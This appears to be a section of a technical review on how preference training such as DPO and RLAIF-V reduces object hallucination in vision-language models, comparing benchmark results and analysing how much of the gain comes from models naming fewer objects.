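*RLHF-V* tests more directly whether preference training weakens a model's habit of naming objects that usually go with a scene. It compares how often a model invents common objects in general with how often it invents them in scenes where they are typical, such as a chair in a living room. Across four kinds of scene, the increase averaged 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and only 1.7 for the RLHF-V model. The paper takes this as evidence that the model has learned not to over-generalise. The RLHF-V model did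 make far fewer errors, but typical scenes raised both models' error rates by almost the same proportion, about 42% for LLaVA-1.5 and 43% for the RLHF-V model. The comparison is imperfect because the RLHF-V model did not start from LLaVA-1.5, and the paper gives no results on this test for the model it did start from.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured something related. Their training data, which came from SENTINEL, includes a correct description of the image as part of the input. For each pair they computed the margin, which is the amount inside σ in the DPO loss, with this description and again without it. They call the difference contextual preference gain:

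gain = margin with the description − margin without it

The gain was close to zero for DPO and two of its variants. Models with a higher gain hallucinated less. Ko and colleagues conclude that models still ignore context after DPO.

The image was present in both conditions, so this is only indirect evidence about whether models ignore images. A VLM that interpreted the image perfectly would also have a gain of zero, because the description would add no information. The correlation between gain and hallucination counts against that explanation, but it does not show that a higher gain causes the lower hallucination rate. The descriptions clearly matter during training. LLaVA-1.5-7B invented objects in 5.9% of its Object HalBench responses after training on pairs that included the descriptions, and in 27.4% after DPO on the same data without them.

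Their method, C²-DPO, rewards the gain directly:

loss = DPO loss with the description + λ₁ · [−log σ(gain)] + λ₂ · DPO loss without it

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are between 0.3 and 0.5. The last term stops the model from increasing the gain by doing worse without the description. With all three terms, the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 5.9% to 4.8%. Object HalBench usually has 300 test items, so this improvement amounts to about three descriptions. Adding only the gain term left the rate at 5.9%, and adding only the last term raised it to 7.1%.

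## How far do hallucination rates fall?

Training aimed at reducing hallucination lowers the share of image descriptions that name an absent object, but the published reductions range from under 10% to over 90%. The largest reductions are for LLaVA-1.5, which names an absent object in about half of its detailed descriptions. Newer models improve less. Scores on yes/no questions often stay flat or fall, mostly because the trained models answer "yes" less often.

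### The first results

Early gains were small for LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues' 2023 model, and moderate for RLHF-V. RLAIF-V did much better in 2024, cutting the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object by more than half.

Later papers often rank these models side by side, which can mislead. Xiao and colleagues list AMBER hallucination rates (the share of descriptions with at least one invented object) of 39.0% for LLaVA-RLHF, 36.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and 25.1% for RLHF-V. Neither LLaVA-RLHF nor RLHF-V started from LLaVA-1.5. Sun and colleagues published LLaVA-RLHF in September 2023, a month before the LLaVA-1.5 paper, and fine-tuned their own starting model. The rates therefore reflect differences between the starting models as well as preference training, and don't show that RLHF made LLaVA-1.5 worse or that human corrections made it better.

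The same problem affects other comparisons. Yang and colleagues list LLaVA-RLHF under LLaVA-1.5-7B in their results, with AMBER hallucination rates of 46.6% and 34.7% respectively. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) describes all its comparison methods as using LLaVA-1.5.

Even for HSA-DPO, Xiao and colleagues' own method, the size of the LLaVA-1.5 baseline is unclear. Both later papers attribute HSA-DPO's AMBER rate of 13.4% to a model with 13 billion parameters, but the LLaVA-1.5 figures beside it look more like those of the 7-billion-parameter version. Yang and colleagues measured 34.7% for the smaller version and 31.8% for the larger. With the larger version as the baseline, the fall would be 58% rather than 63%. The abstract of Xiao and colleagues' paper gives the fall as 36.1%.

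### Before and after on the same model

The table below includes only pairs in which the trained model started from the model named beside it. Every figure is the percentage of descriptions that name at least one absent object, with the relative fall in brackets. The CHAIRs column gives results on Object HalBench, except for HalluVL-DPO, which has its own CHAIR test. Greedy decoding means the model always writes its most probable next token, so repeated runs give the same text. A dash under "Decoding" means the decoding method is uncertain.

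Four of the training methods are new here:

- APASI, from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, has the VLM insert errors into its own answers to make the rejected ones.
- HalluVL-DPO, from Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, gets its pairs mainly by giving the VLM correct and incorrect hints.
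- ViPSy, from Nam and Jeong, samples answers from the VLM with a list of objects that a larger model has confirmed, then has that larger model pick the best and worst.
- The severity margin, from Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, asks for a wider gap between two answers when the rejected one contains serious errors.

| Starting model | Training | CHAIRs | AMBER | Decoding | Tested by |
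|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V | 55.7 → 16.0 (71%) | 34.7 → 16.2 (53%) | greedy | Yang and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V | 51.0 → 20.8 (59%) | | – | Lu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V | 51.3 → 8.6 (83%) | 36.8 → 15.8 (57%) | – | Nam and Jeong |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID | 55.7 → 50.7 (9%) | 34.7 → 34.3 (1%) | greedy | Yang and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO on HSA-DPO's pairs | 53.0 → 37.7 (29%) | 35.9 → 25.2 (30%) | – | Alqahtani and colleagues |
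| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Severity margin | 53.0 → 36.0 (32%) | 35.9 → 25.5 (29%) | – | Alqahtani and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | HalluVL-DPO | 53.0 → 12.0 (77%) | | greedy | Khayatan and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViPSy | 51.3 → 4.0 (92%) | 36.8 → 9.6 (74%) | – | Nam and Jeong |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, fine-tuned on corrections | OPA-DPO | 31.3 → 16.3 (48%) | 21.4 → 12.8 (40%) | greedy | Yang and colleagues |
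| Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie (general feedback) | 36.0 → 25.3 (30%) | 31.0 → 29.0 (6%) | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | HSA-DPO | 36.0 → 11.0 (69%) | 31.0 → 19.0 (39%) | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | APASI | 38.1 → 28.8 (24%) | | – | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | APASI | 44.4 → 23.8 (46%) | | – | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | HalluVL-DPO | 37.8 → 23.4 (38%) | | greedy | Khayatan and colleagues |
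| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ViPSy | 9.0 → 7.6 (16%) | 26.4 → 23.3 (12%) | – | Nam and Jeong |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | ViPSy | 11.6 → 9.6 (17%) | 8.3 → 7.8 (6%) | – | Nam and Jeong |
| InternVL3.5-8B | ViPSy | 8.3 → 7.3 (12%) | 24.6 → 17.3 (30%) | – | Nam and Jeong |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | ViPSy | 5.6 → 5.0 (11%) | 38.8 → 29.4 (24%) | – | Nam and Jeong |

RLAIF-V appears three times because its Object HalBench result depends heavily on who ran the test. The three papers roughly agree on the starting model, at 51 to 56%, but report 8.6%, 16.0% and 20.8% for the trained model. With 300 descriptions, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 8.6% and 20.8%. The cause is probably the way each group ran Object HalBench, since two of the papers agree closely on AMBER, at 15.8% and 16.2%. Differences in the prompt or the permitted length of the description would be enough to cause the gap, and some groups use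 only 50 of the benchmark's images. POVID's result also varies, from 31.6% in Nam and Jeong to 50.7% in Yang and colleagues.

The papers' figures differ even more for the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. For LLaVA-1.5-7B before any preference training, Lu and colleagues report 13.7%, Yang and colleagues 16.0%, and Nam and Jeong 25.9%. The last figure is close to the 26.4% that Lee got by counting each object once per caption, so Nam and Jeong may have counted the same way. A reduction is therefore meaningful only if the same group measured both models in the same way.

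Objects missing from the MSCOCO labels could account for much of the lowest rates, such as ViPSy's 4.0% (12 of 300 descriptions).

These benchmarks count objects with word lists, so no AI judge affects them. MMHal-Bench does use an AI judge, and Yang and colleagues report that RLAIF-V also reduced hallucination there, with the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers containing a hallucination falling from 61% to 38%. That is a large change even for a benchmark of 96 questions. But the gain may not carry over to a stronger model. In *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2-VL-7B's MMHal-Bench score fell from 3.6 to 3.4 after training on RLAIF-V's preference pairs.

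Nearly all of these results concern invented objects. Xiao and colleagues also tested HSA-DPO on AMBER's questions about attributes, numbers, actions and relations. Scores rose for every type of error, but only slightly for actions and relations, perhaps because few of the training pairs contained such errors.

### Models newer than LLaVA-1.5

ViPSy reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench rate by 92%, but reduced the rates of four newer models by only 11 to 17%. The four smaller reductions each amount to between two and six descriptions out of 300, so any of them could be due to chance. Chance is easier to rule out on AMBER, which has 1,004 images. Rates there fell by 7 points for InternVL3.5 and 9 points for Kimi-VL, which is too much to be sampling error, but the falls of 3 points for Qwen2.5-VL and half a point for mPLUG-Owl3 might be.

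The effect is smaller partly because the newer models had fewer errors to remove, at least on Object HalBench. Alibaba had also already trained Qwen2.5-VL with DPO, so its before-and-after figures measure the effect of a second round of preference training. Qwen2-VL, the previous generation, started with much higher rates, and two groups using different methods lowered them by 38% and 46%.

The models' ranking also depends on the benchmark. Kimi-VL has the lowest starting rate of the four on Object HalBench and the highest on AMBER. mPLUG-Owl3 makes errors in only 8.3% of its AMBER descriptions, but on average 5.4% of the objects in each description are invented. Since all of these come from the flawed 8.3%, about 65% of the objects named in those descriptions must be invented, compared with 19% in Qwen2.5-VL's flawed descriptions. This is only plausible if mPLUG-Owl3's flawed descriptions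 name very few objects.

All the models in the table have open weights, so outside researchers could train them further and test both versions. For a comparable result on a commercial model, its developer would have to test the checkpoint from just before preference training. A lower hallucination rate in a new release does not show the effect of preference training alone, because the encoder, the language model and the instruction data may also have changed.

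### Does it help to penalise serious errors more?

Alqahtani and colleagues partly repeated HSA-DPO in a November 2026 study. They used the 8,386 preference pairs that Xiao and colleagues had released to train LLaVA-1.5-7B in four ways: with ordinary DPO, with HSA-DPO's severity-weighted loss, and with two versions of their own severity margin.

For their own versions, they first had two small commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, judge whether the image better supported the preferred answer in each pair. A pair passed if either judge approved. LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote the preferred answers that failed, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the rewrites. In the "zero-shot" version, the judges worked from written criteria alone and passed 7,818 pairs. In the "two-shot" version, they also saw two worked examples and passed 7,132. After the rewrites, the totals were similar, at 8,062 and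 7,878.

The training loss was

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ − λ · *S*])

where Δ is the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, and *S* is the average severity of the rejected answer's errors on a scale from 0 to 1. A more serious error raises the loss until the model separates the two answers further.

With the chosen settings, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, this term could hardly make a difference, because it changes the amount inside σ by at most 0.05. At the start of training, ordinary DPO scales each update by σ(0) = 0.5. For the most severe errors, the term raises this factor to σ(0.05) = 0.512, an increase of about 2.5%.

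The results fit that calculation. The Object HalBench rate fell from 53.0% to 37.7% with ordinary DPO, 38.0% with HSA-DPO's loss, 36.0% with the zero-shot version and 40.3% with the two-shot version. The gap between the best version and ordinary DPO is five descriptions out of 300. On AMBER, HSA-DPO's loss had the lowest rate, 25.1%, and all four were within two points of each other. Alqahtani and colleagues conclude that the severity-aware versions are not uniformly better. Screening, repairs and the loss all changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

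In the original HSA-DPO work, Xiao and colleagues reported an Object HalBench rate of 5.3% after training on their preference pairs. Alqahtani and colleagues used the same released pairs and a loss that follows the released method, but got 38.0%. They used a smaller model and trained for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, and the two groups may also have run the benchmark differently. The size of a reduction evidently depends on much more than the preference data and the loss, so a single published figure is a poor guide to what another team would get.

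### General helpfulness and targeted training

Preference data can also reward good answers in general. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from a pool of 12 VLMs for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Silkie is Qwen-VL-Chat trained on 80,000 comparisons based on these ratings. HSA-DPO has also been applied to Qwen-VL-Chat, so the two kinds of training can be compared from the same starting model.

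HSA-DPO's targeted training reduced hallucination far more than Silkie's training did. The Object HalBench rate fell from 36.0% for the starting model to 25.3% for Silkie and 11.0% for HSA-DPO. On AMBER, Silkie improved by 2 points and HSA-DPO by 12. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' early result, in which ordinary RLHF made answers more helpful without improving the MMHal-Bench score. However, the two models' training data also differed. HSA-DPO's rejected answers came from Qwen-VL-Chat itself and included many detailed descriptions, which both benchmarks also ask for. Silkie learned from other models' answers to a wider range of questions.

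Wang, Liao and colleagues held more conditions constant by training the same starting models on several preference datasets with the same settings, but they tested mainly on questions rather than image descriptions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLFeedback lowered the POPE score from 84.8 to 74.8, while RLHF-V's data left it almost unchanged at 84.6 and RLAIF-V's raised it to 85.4. Yet VLFeedback also produced the best score on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about charts, maps and optical illusions, raising it from 25.9 to 32.0. The pattern was the same but smaller on Qwen2-VL-7B, where POPE fell 1.5 points and HallusionBench rose 2.2.

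General preference training doesn't always lower POPE scores. Wang, Liao and colleagues built a dataset, IPA, by checking candidate answers against reference answers to a wide range of visual questions. Although IPA was not aimed at hallucination, training on it raised Qwen2-VL-7B's POPE score from 86.2 to 87.2 and its HallusionBench score from 50.0 to 54.3, more than any of the datasets that targeted hallucination did. Preferences based on whether an answer is correct may therefore work better for such tests than preferences based on general ratings or on finding hallucinations. However, IPA's training questions resemble the test questions more closely, which may explain some of the gain. The study also had no image-description benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the model invents fewer objects unprompted.

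The targeted datasets also had drawbacks. Training on RLAIF-V's data lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended visual questions, from 63.1 to 58.2, while IPA raised it to 64.2.

### Better descriptions, but not better yes/no answers

The contrast is clearest in Lu and colleagues' results for RLAIF-V. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained an invented object fell from 51.0% to 20.8%, but the model's F1 score on POPE also fell, from 85.9 to 78.9. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects in the image for which the model answers "yes").

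In most other studies the change is smaller. Alqahtani and colleagues found that adversarial F1 fell from 84.18 to between 83.87 and 83.91, which is too little to matter by itself. HalluVL-DPO changed POPE accuracy from 87.6% to 86.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 86.9% to 87.1% on Qwen2-VL-7B. With HSA-DPO, Qwen-VL-Chat's adversarial F1 rose from 82.8 to 82.9. All of these changes are much smaller than the improvement in descriptions.

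A shift away from "yes" explains most of the difference. Yang and colleagues report POPE accuracy *A* and precision *P* on the 3,000 adversarial questions, half of which concern objects that are present. Recall follows from these:

recall = *P* · (2*A* − 1) ÷ (2*P* − 1)

LLaVA-1.5-7B has an accuracy of 0.849 and a precision of 0.891, so its recall is 80%. The trained model, RLAIF-V, has an accuracy of 0.816 and a precision of 0.950, so its recall is 67%. RLAIF-V wrongly answered "yes" to about 53 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects, compared with 146 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But it also answered "yes" to about 194 fewer of the questions about objects that were present. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points because these 194 additional errors outnumbered the 93 it avoided.

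Yang and colleagues also attribute their models' POPE results to fewer "yes" answers, but they say this raised accuracy on positive samples and lowered it on negative ones. Their figures imply the reverse if "positive" refers to questions about objects that are in the image. F1 exaggerates the loss because it doesn't count correct "no" answers. By the same calculation, RLAIF-V's F1 fell by nearly 6 points.

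Khayatan and colleagues measured the shift directly with HalluScope, a larger test of the same kind. Each image has one question about an object that is present and another about an absent object that often appears with it, such as a baseball cap in a picture of a baseball game. After training with HalluVL-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" less often to both kinds of question.

A measure from signal detection theory, d′, can separate a change in the model's readiness to answer "yes" from a change in its ability to tell present objects from absent ones:

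d′ = *z*(share of "yes" for present objects) − *z*(share of "yes" for absent objects)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of object apart has a d′ of 0. Under the usual assumptions, becoming more cautious about answering "yes" lowers both shares but leaves d′ the same. The values below are calculated from the published scores.

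| Test and model | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| POPE, after RLAIF-V | 67% | 4% | 2.2 |
| HalluScope, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95% | 42% | 1.8 |
| HalluScope, after HalluVL-DPO | 87% | 24% | 1.9 |
| HalluScope, Qwen2-VL-7B | 93% | 15% | 2.6 |
| HalluScope, after HalluVL-DPO | 93% | 17% | 2.5 |

In all three pairs, training barely changes d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes present objects from absent ones. On LLaVA-1.5, training made "yes" answers rarer. This helped on HalluScope, where the starting model answered "yes" far too often, and hurt on POPE, where it was already fairly cautious. On Qwen2-VL-7B, training neither shifted how often the model answered "yes" nor improved its ability to distinguish objects, even though HalluVL-DPO lowered its CHAIRs from 37.8% to 23.4%.

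The same caution appears in answers to questions that assume an object is present, such as "What is the color of the chair?" Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B almost never objected when the object was missing. After HalluVL-DPO, it correctly handled 71% of questions with false premises on the CP-Bench benchmark, but its success on questions with true premises fell from 100% to 76%.

A shift toward caution could also explain why yes/no tests give conflicting results. Lu and colleagues found that RLAIF-V raised F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions from 74.7 to 84.5 but lowered it on POPE. A more cautious model would score higher on a test where most errors are a wrong "yes" and lower on one where most are a wrong "no".

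Another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that training on descriptions does not directly teach a model to answer yes/no questions. To test this, they told the models to describe the image before answering. The starting model's POPE F1 rose from 85.9 to 86.9, and their most heavily trained model overtook it, rising from 85.0 to 87.4. The better descriptions evidently helped with the answers. But a lack of practice can't fully explain the results, because a fifth of HalluVL-DPO's training examples were POPE-style questions and its POPE accuracy still did not improve on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

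Errors in POPE's answer key make even the direction of the change uncertain. Neuhaus and Hein found far more wrong labels among the "yes" answers than among the "no" answers, so a model that answers "no" more often unfairly loses marks. At the error rate they found, about 140 of the 1,500 "yes" labels would be wrong. If RLAIF-V's 194 extra "no" answers included all of these, its apparent loss of 101 correct answers would become a gain of 179. The true figure is probably much lower, because the starting model must already have answered "no" to some of the mislabelled questions.

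## How much of the fall comes from naming fewer objects?

A model can lower its hallucination rate by leaving out the objects it identifies with the least confidence, even if it recognizes objects no better than before. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on one half of the objects it might name and 60% of the time on the other half. If it names them all, 22.5% of its mentions are wrong. If it names only the first half, 5% are wrong.

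Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. They trained InstructBLIP, an early VLM, with two different rewards. When they rewarded only a low CHAIR score, the share of named objects that were invented fell from 27.1% to 6.3%, but recall (the share of objects in the image that the model named) also fell, from 71.3% to 20.6%. When the reward combined precision with recall, the invented share fell almost as far, to 6.8%, while recall stayed at 70.2%, more than three times as high as with the first reward.

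Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, call this behaviour risk suppression. They tested six methods that change how a VLM writes its answer without training it. On LLaVA-NeXT, methods with less hallucination also tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of 0.73 on MSCOCO captions and 0.70 on AMBER. Each correlation comes from only seven points, and there were exceptions, such as a method that raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage on AMBER from 48.7% to 51.4% while slightly reducing its hallucinations. These results make risk suppression a plausible explanation for the gains from preference training too, but they don't test that explanation.

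### Four trained models and their starting model

Lee directly tested how much of the fall comes from naming fewer objects in November 2026 by comparing LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public models that other groups had made from it by preference training. Each model described 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail, using greedy decoding.

| Model | Object mentions that are invented (CHAIRi) | Recall | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption | F1 |
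|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 | 76.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 | 78.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 | 76.5 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 | 75.7 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 | 77.3 |

All four trained models name fewer kinds of object, but their captions stay long. RLAIF-V writes slightly more than the starting model but names one fewer kind of object per picture. Lee's figures imply that RLAIF-V names about 70 fewer invented objects and 35 fewer real ones per 100 captions.

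F1 here counts each kind of object once per caption. None of the four changes in F1 was statistically distinguishable from zero. On a second set of 500 MSCOCO photographs, the only clear change was a fall of 2.0 points for CSR. By this measure, the trained models' extra precision roughly made up for the objects they left out.

### Stopping the starting model early

F1 doesn't measure how much of the drop in hallucination rate could come just from naming fewer objects. To estimate this, Lee compared each trained model with a version of the starting model that has the same recall.

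A language model ends an answer by choosing a special end-of-text token, which it scores alongside every possible next word. Adding a constant, called a bias, to this token's score makes the model stop sooner. Lee raised the bias until the starting model's recall matched the trained model's, then compared their hallucination rates. The bias doesn't change the starting model's weights, so the model reaches the lower rate without training.

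With greedy decoding, a single run gives the results for every positive bias. The bias affects only whether the caption ends, not which word comes next, so a biased caption is the original cut short. If the best next word has a log-probability of −0.5 and the end-of-text token has −4, any bias of 3.5 or more would end the caption there, unless it had already ended. Plotting the hallucination rate against recall for all biases gives an early-stopping curve. To avoid fitting the bias to particular images, Lee chose it on half of the images and compared the models on the other half, over five random splits.

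The share of the gain that early stopping reproduces, which Lee calls the stopping share, is

raw gain = *H*(starting model) − *H*(trained model)

gain left = *H*(starting model stopped at equal recall) − *H*(trained model)

stopping share = 1 − gain left ÷ raw gain

where *H* is the hallucination rate, here CHAIRi. For RLAIF-V, the raw gain is 14.39 − 3.39 = 11.00 points. When the starting model stops early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its rate is about 7.65%, which leaves a gain of 4.26 points. The stopping share is therefore 1 − 4.26 ÷ 11.00, or 61%.

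The table gives the share for the three models with large gains. The figures in brackets are the percentage points left at equal recall. The AMBER column uses that benchmark's own versions of CHAIRi and recall.

| | MSCOCO, first set | MSCOCO, second set | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61% (4.3) | 58% (5.0) | 20% (3.6) |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77% (2.4) | 61% (4.6) | 64% (1.6) |
| CSR | 86% (1.3) | 74% (2.5) | 103% (−0.1) |

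On MSCOCO, early stopping reproduces 58% to 86% of the gain. It reproduces much less of RLAIF-V's gain on AMBER because RLAIF-V's coverage there fell only from 51.8% to 50.0%, so the starting model had to stop only slightly early to match it. RLAIF-V may also have kept many objects that AMBER counts and CHAIR does not. HA-DPO's raw gain was too small to calculate a meaningful share for early stopping, and its gain at equal recall was not clearly different from zero on any of the three sets.

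Naming fewer objects accounts for a larger share of the fall in CHAIRs, the caption-level measure that most papers emphasise, partly because the shortened captions have fewer chances to include an error. Lee's figures for the first MSCOCO set imply shares of about 77% for RLAIF-V, 86% for CHAIR-DPO and 104% for CSR.

The stopping share shows only that shortening captions, a crude change that cannot improve the model's vision, achieves much of the same reduction as training. It does not mean that 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement came from stopping early, because RLAIF-V does not stop early. At equal recall, its captions average 93 words and the shortened ones 52. Shortening removes the end of the caption, where many errors occur, whereas the trained models leave objects out of captions that remain long.

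This difference also explains why controlling for length misses most of the effect of naming fewer objects. When Lee matched the average number of words instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of the gain, and none of RLAIF-V's.

The starting model can sometimes do better than it does with early stopping. When Lee asked it to describe the image "briefly" instead of "in detail", CHAIRi fell from 14.4% to 11.5%, about a quarter of RLAIF-V's gain, while recall fell only from 80.5% to 79.0%. But deleting the objects that the starting model had named with low confidence worked worse than cutting the caption short. Filtering by the model's own confidence is evidently not enough to make its captions as accurate as the trained models'.

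### What happened to the missing objects?

Longer captions brought back few of the missing objects, which suggests that the trained models had not merely learned to stop too soon. Lee lengthened their captions by giving the end-of-text token a negative bias. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost recall on MSCOCO before too many captions reached the length limit. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 words to 117, but only 38 of the 989 added object mentions named anything new. A typical addition by RLAIF-V was a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake, in a caption that had already mentioned the people and the cake.

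This result leaves open whether the trained models can recognize the missing objects. The test made them continue a description they had already finished, which encourages a closing summary. A question such as "What else is in the picture?" might get a different answer, but Lee used only one prompt.

Lee also tested the use of the image more directly, by giving each model the starting model's captions and measuring how much training had changed the probability of each object word. With RLAIF-V, a typical real object became about 15 times less likely and a typical invented one about 1,000 times less likely. When Lee replaced the photograph with an unrelated one, most of the difference between real and invented objects disappeared. RLAIF-V therefore uses the image to select which objects to leave out, although it has also become less likely to name real ones.

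The other three models showed no such improvement. CHAIR-DPO made invented objects about 1.7 times less likely relative to real ones, but the ratio was the same when the model was given the wrong photograph. It may have learned which objects are often wrong in captions, rather than how to check for them in the image. These comparisons use text that the starting model wrote, so the trained models may behave somewhat differently in their own captions.

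On the first MSCOCO set, the starting model's captions named 47 to 48% of the real objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR had missed. Lee therefore tried to restore these objects without further training. If the starting model named an object that the trained model did not, and its confidence in that word was above a threshold, a program added a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" to the trained model's caption. Lee chose the thresholds using the first set of photographs and tested them on the second.

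| | Recall | Distinct objects that are invented | Added objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.1% | 26.9% | |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% | 44.8% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% | 41.4% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% | 44.6% |

Restoration recovers nearly all the lost recall but loses most of the gain in accuracy, and more than half of the added objects are wrong. CHAIR-DPO and CSR are then only one or two points better than the starting model, and no better than that model when it is stopped at the same recall. RLAIF-V keeps a clear advantage of about three points in that comparison.

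The starting model's confidence still helps to choose which objects to add. It separated real from invented candidates with an AUROC of 0.68–0.69. When the correct photograph was replaced with another, the AUROC fell to 0.52–0.54, close to guessing. The starting model therefore had some visual evidence for the real objects that the trained models left out, so training removed some correct and partly grounded information along with the errors.

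All these results come from versions of one 2023 model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with greedy decoding. Except in the "briefly" test, they also rely on a single request for a detailed description. Both sets of photographs for the restoration test came from MSCOCO. Lee measured only objects, so the results don't show whether a model that named fewer objects described their colours and positions better or worse.

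### Training that keeps descriptions informative

Newer models can lose coverage too. In *SARGO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied three existing preference methods to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small 2025 model from Alibaba. All three lowered its AMBER coverage by 5 to 8 points. The paper's own method, also called SARGO, uses reinforcement learning with a reward computed from object labels.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | AMBER descriptions with an invented object | Coverage |
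|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 74.2% |
| mDPO | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 38.5% | 66.6% |
| SymMPO | 36.5% | 66.9% |
| SARGO | 36.7% | 76.2% |
| SARGO without the coverage term | 35.3% | 62.3% |
| SARGO without the length and variety term | 6.8% | 58.0% |

SymMPO and SARGO have almost the same hallucination rate, but SARGO's coverage of the objects is over nine percentage points higher. Without the term that discourages short and repetitive answers, SARGO's training produced an even lower rate, 6.8%, by making the descriptions extremely short.

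SARGO prevents this by comparing each new description with the starting model's description of the same image. Its coverage penalty is

penalty = ½ + ½ · √loss − ½ · gain

Here, loss is the fraction of the starting model's coverage that is missing from the new description, and gain is the fraction of the previously missed objects that the new description adds. Suppose an image has eight objects and the starting model named four. A description that names the same number has a penalty of 0.5. Naming one fewer raises the penalty to 0.75 and naming one more lowers it to 0.375, so dropping an object changes the penalty twice as much as adding one.

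SARGO also divides the credit or blame for a description unevenly among its words. It measures how much more likely each word becomes when the model also receives the image's object labels and reference captions. Words that this information supports get more of the credit in a good description and less of the blame in a bad one.

*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole clauses. They found that a single reward for a whole answer made Qwen2.5-VL-7B write less, because one invented object lowered the probability of everything else in the answer. With one such method, the number of separate facts in a detailed description fell from 41.6 to 31.7. Their method, SCAPO, scores a clause −1 if it contains any invented object, −0.1 if it names no recognised object, and +1 if it adds a new real one. Repeating a real object gets no reward, which removes the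 incentive for the padding that Lee observed.

The clause scores depend on knowing which objects are present and which are absent, so Long and colleagues labelled 5,000 images for 160 kinds of object, twice as many kinds as MSCOCO has. With these labels, SCAPO raised AMBER coverage from 64.0% to 73.2%, but the share of named objects that were invented hardly changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. On MSCOCO, coverage rose from 64.3% to 73.7% and the share invented fell from 15.1% to 13.4%. With MSCOCO's labels instead, AMBER coverage rose only to 66.1%, so the wider vocabulary accounts for most of the improvement in AMBER coverage.

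They summarise the two measures in a single caption score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage:

score = 2 · (1 − *h*) · *c* ÷ [(1 − *h*) + *c*]

where *h* is the share of named objects that are invented and *c* is coverage. SCAPO raised this score on AMBER from 76.5 to 82.8. Ordinary DPO also raised it, to 77.7, while OPA-DPO lowered it to 67.8. Preference training therefore doesn't have to make descriptions less informative overall. But the score fixes how much coverage is worth one point of accuracy, a choice that Lee's comparison at equal recall avoids.

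Other methods, including *BalCapRL* (2026) and *CCCaption* (2026), also reward correctness and completeness separately. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning with computed rewards rather than preferences between answers. Preference training could apply the same principle, for example by choosing pairs in which both answers name about the same number of real objects.

### Is it better to say less when unsure?

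One argument for preference training is that a model should leave out an object it is unsure of. Lee's data partly support this. On the second set of photographs, 73.1% of the objects that the starting model named were actually in the photographs. Of the objects it named that a trained model left out, only 38.5% to 41.8% were. The trained models therefore left out mostly errors, and for many uses avoiding those errors is worth missing some real objects.

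Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) makes the choice explicit by having an AI judge list the differences between a model's caption and a reference caption, then check each against the image. Increasing the penalty for serious errors reduced invented claims from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption but raised missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92, or one more omission for every two inventions avoided. That would suit someone who wants reliable captions for an image archive, but perhaps not a blind person who needs to know about every obstacle in a room.

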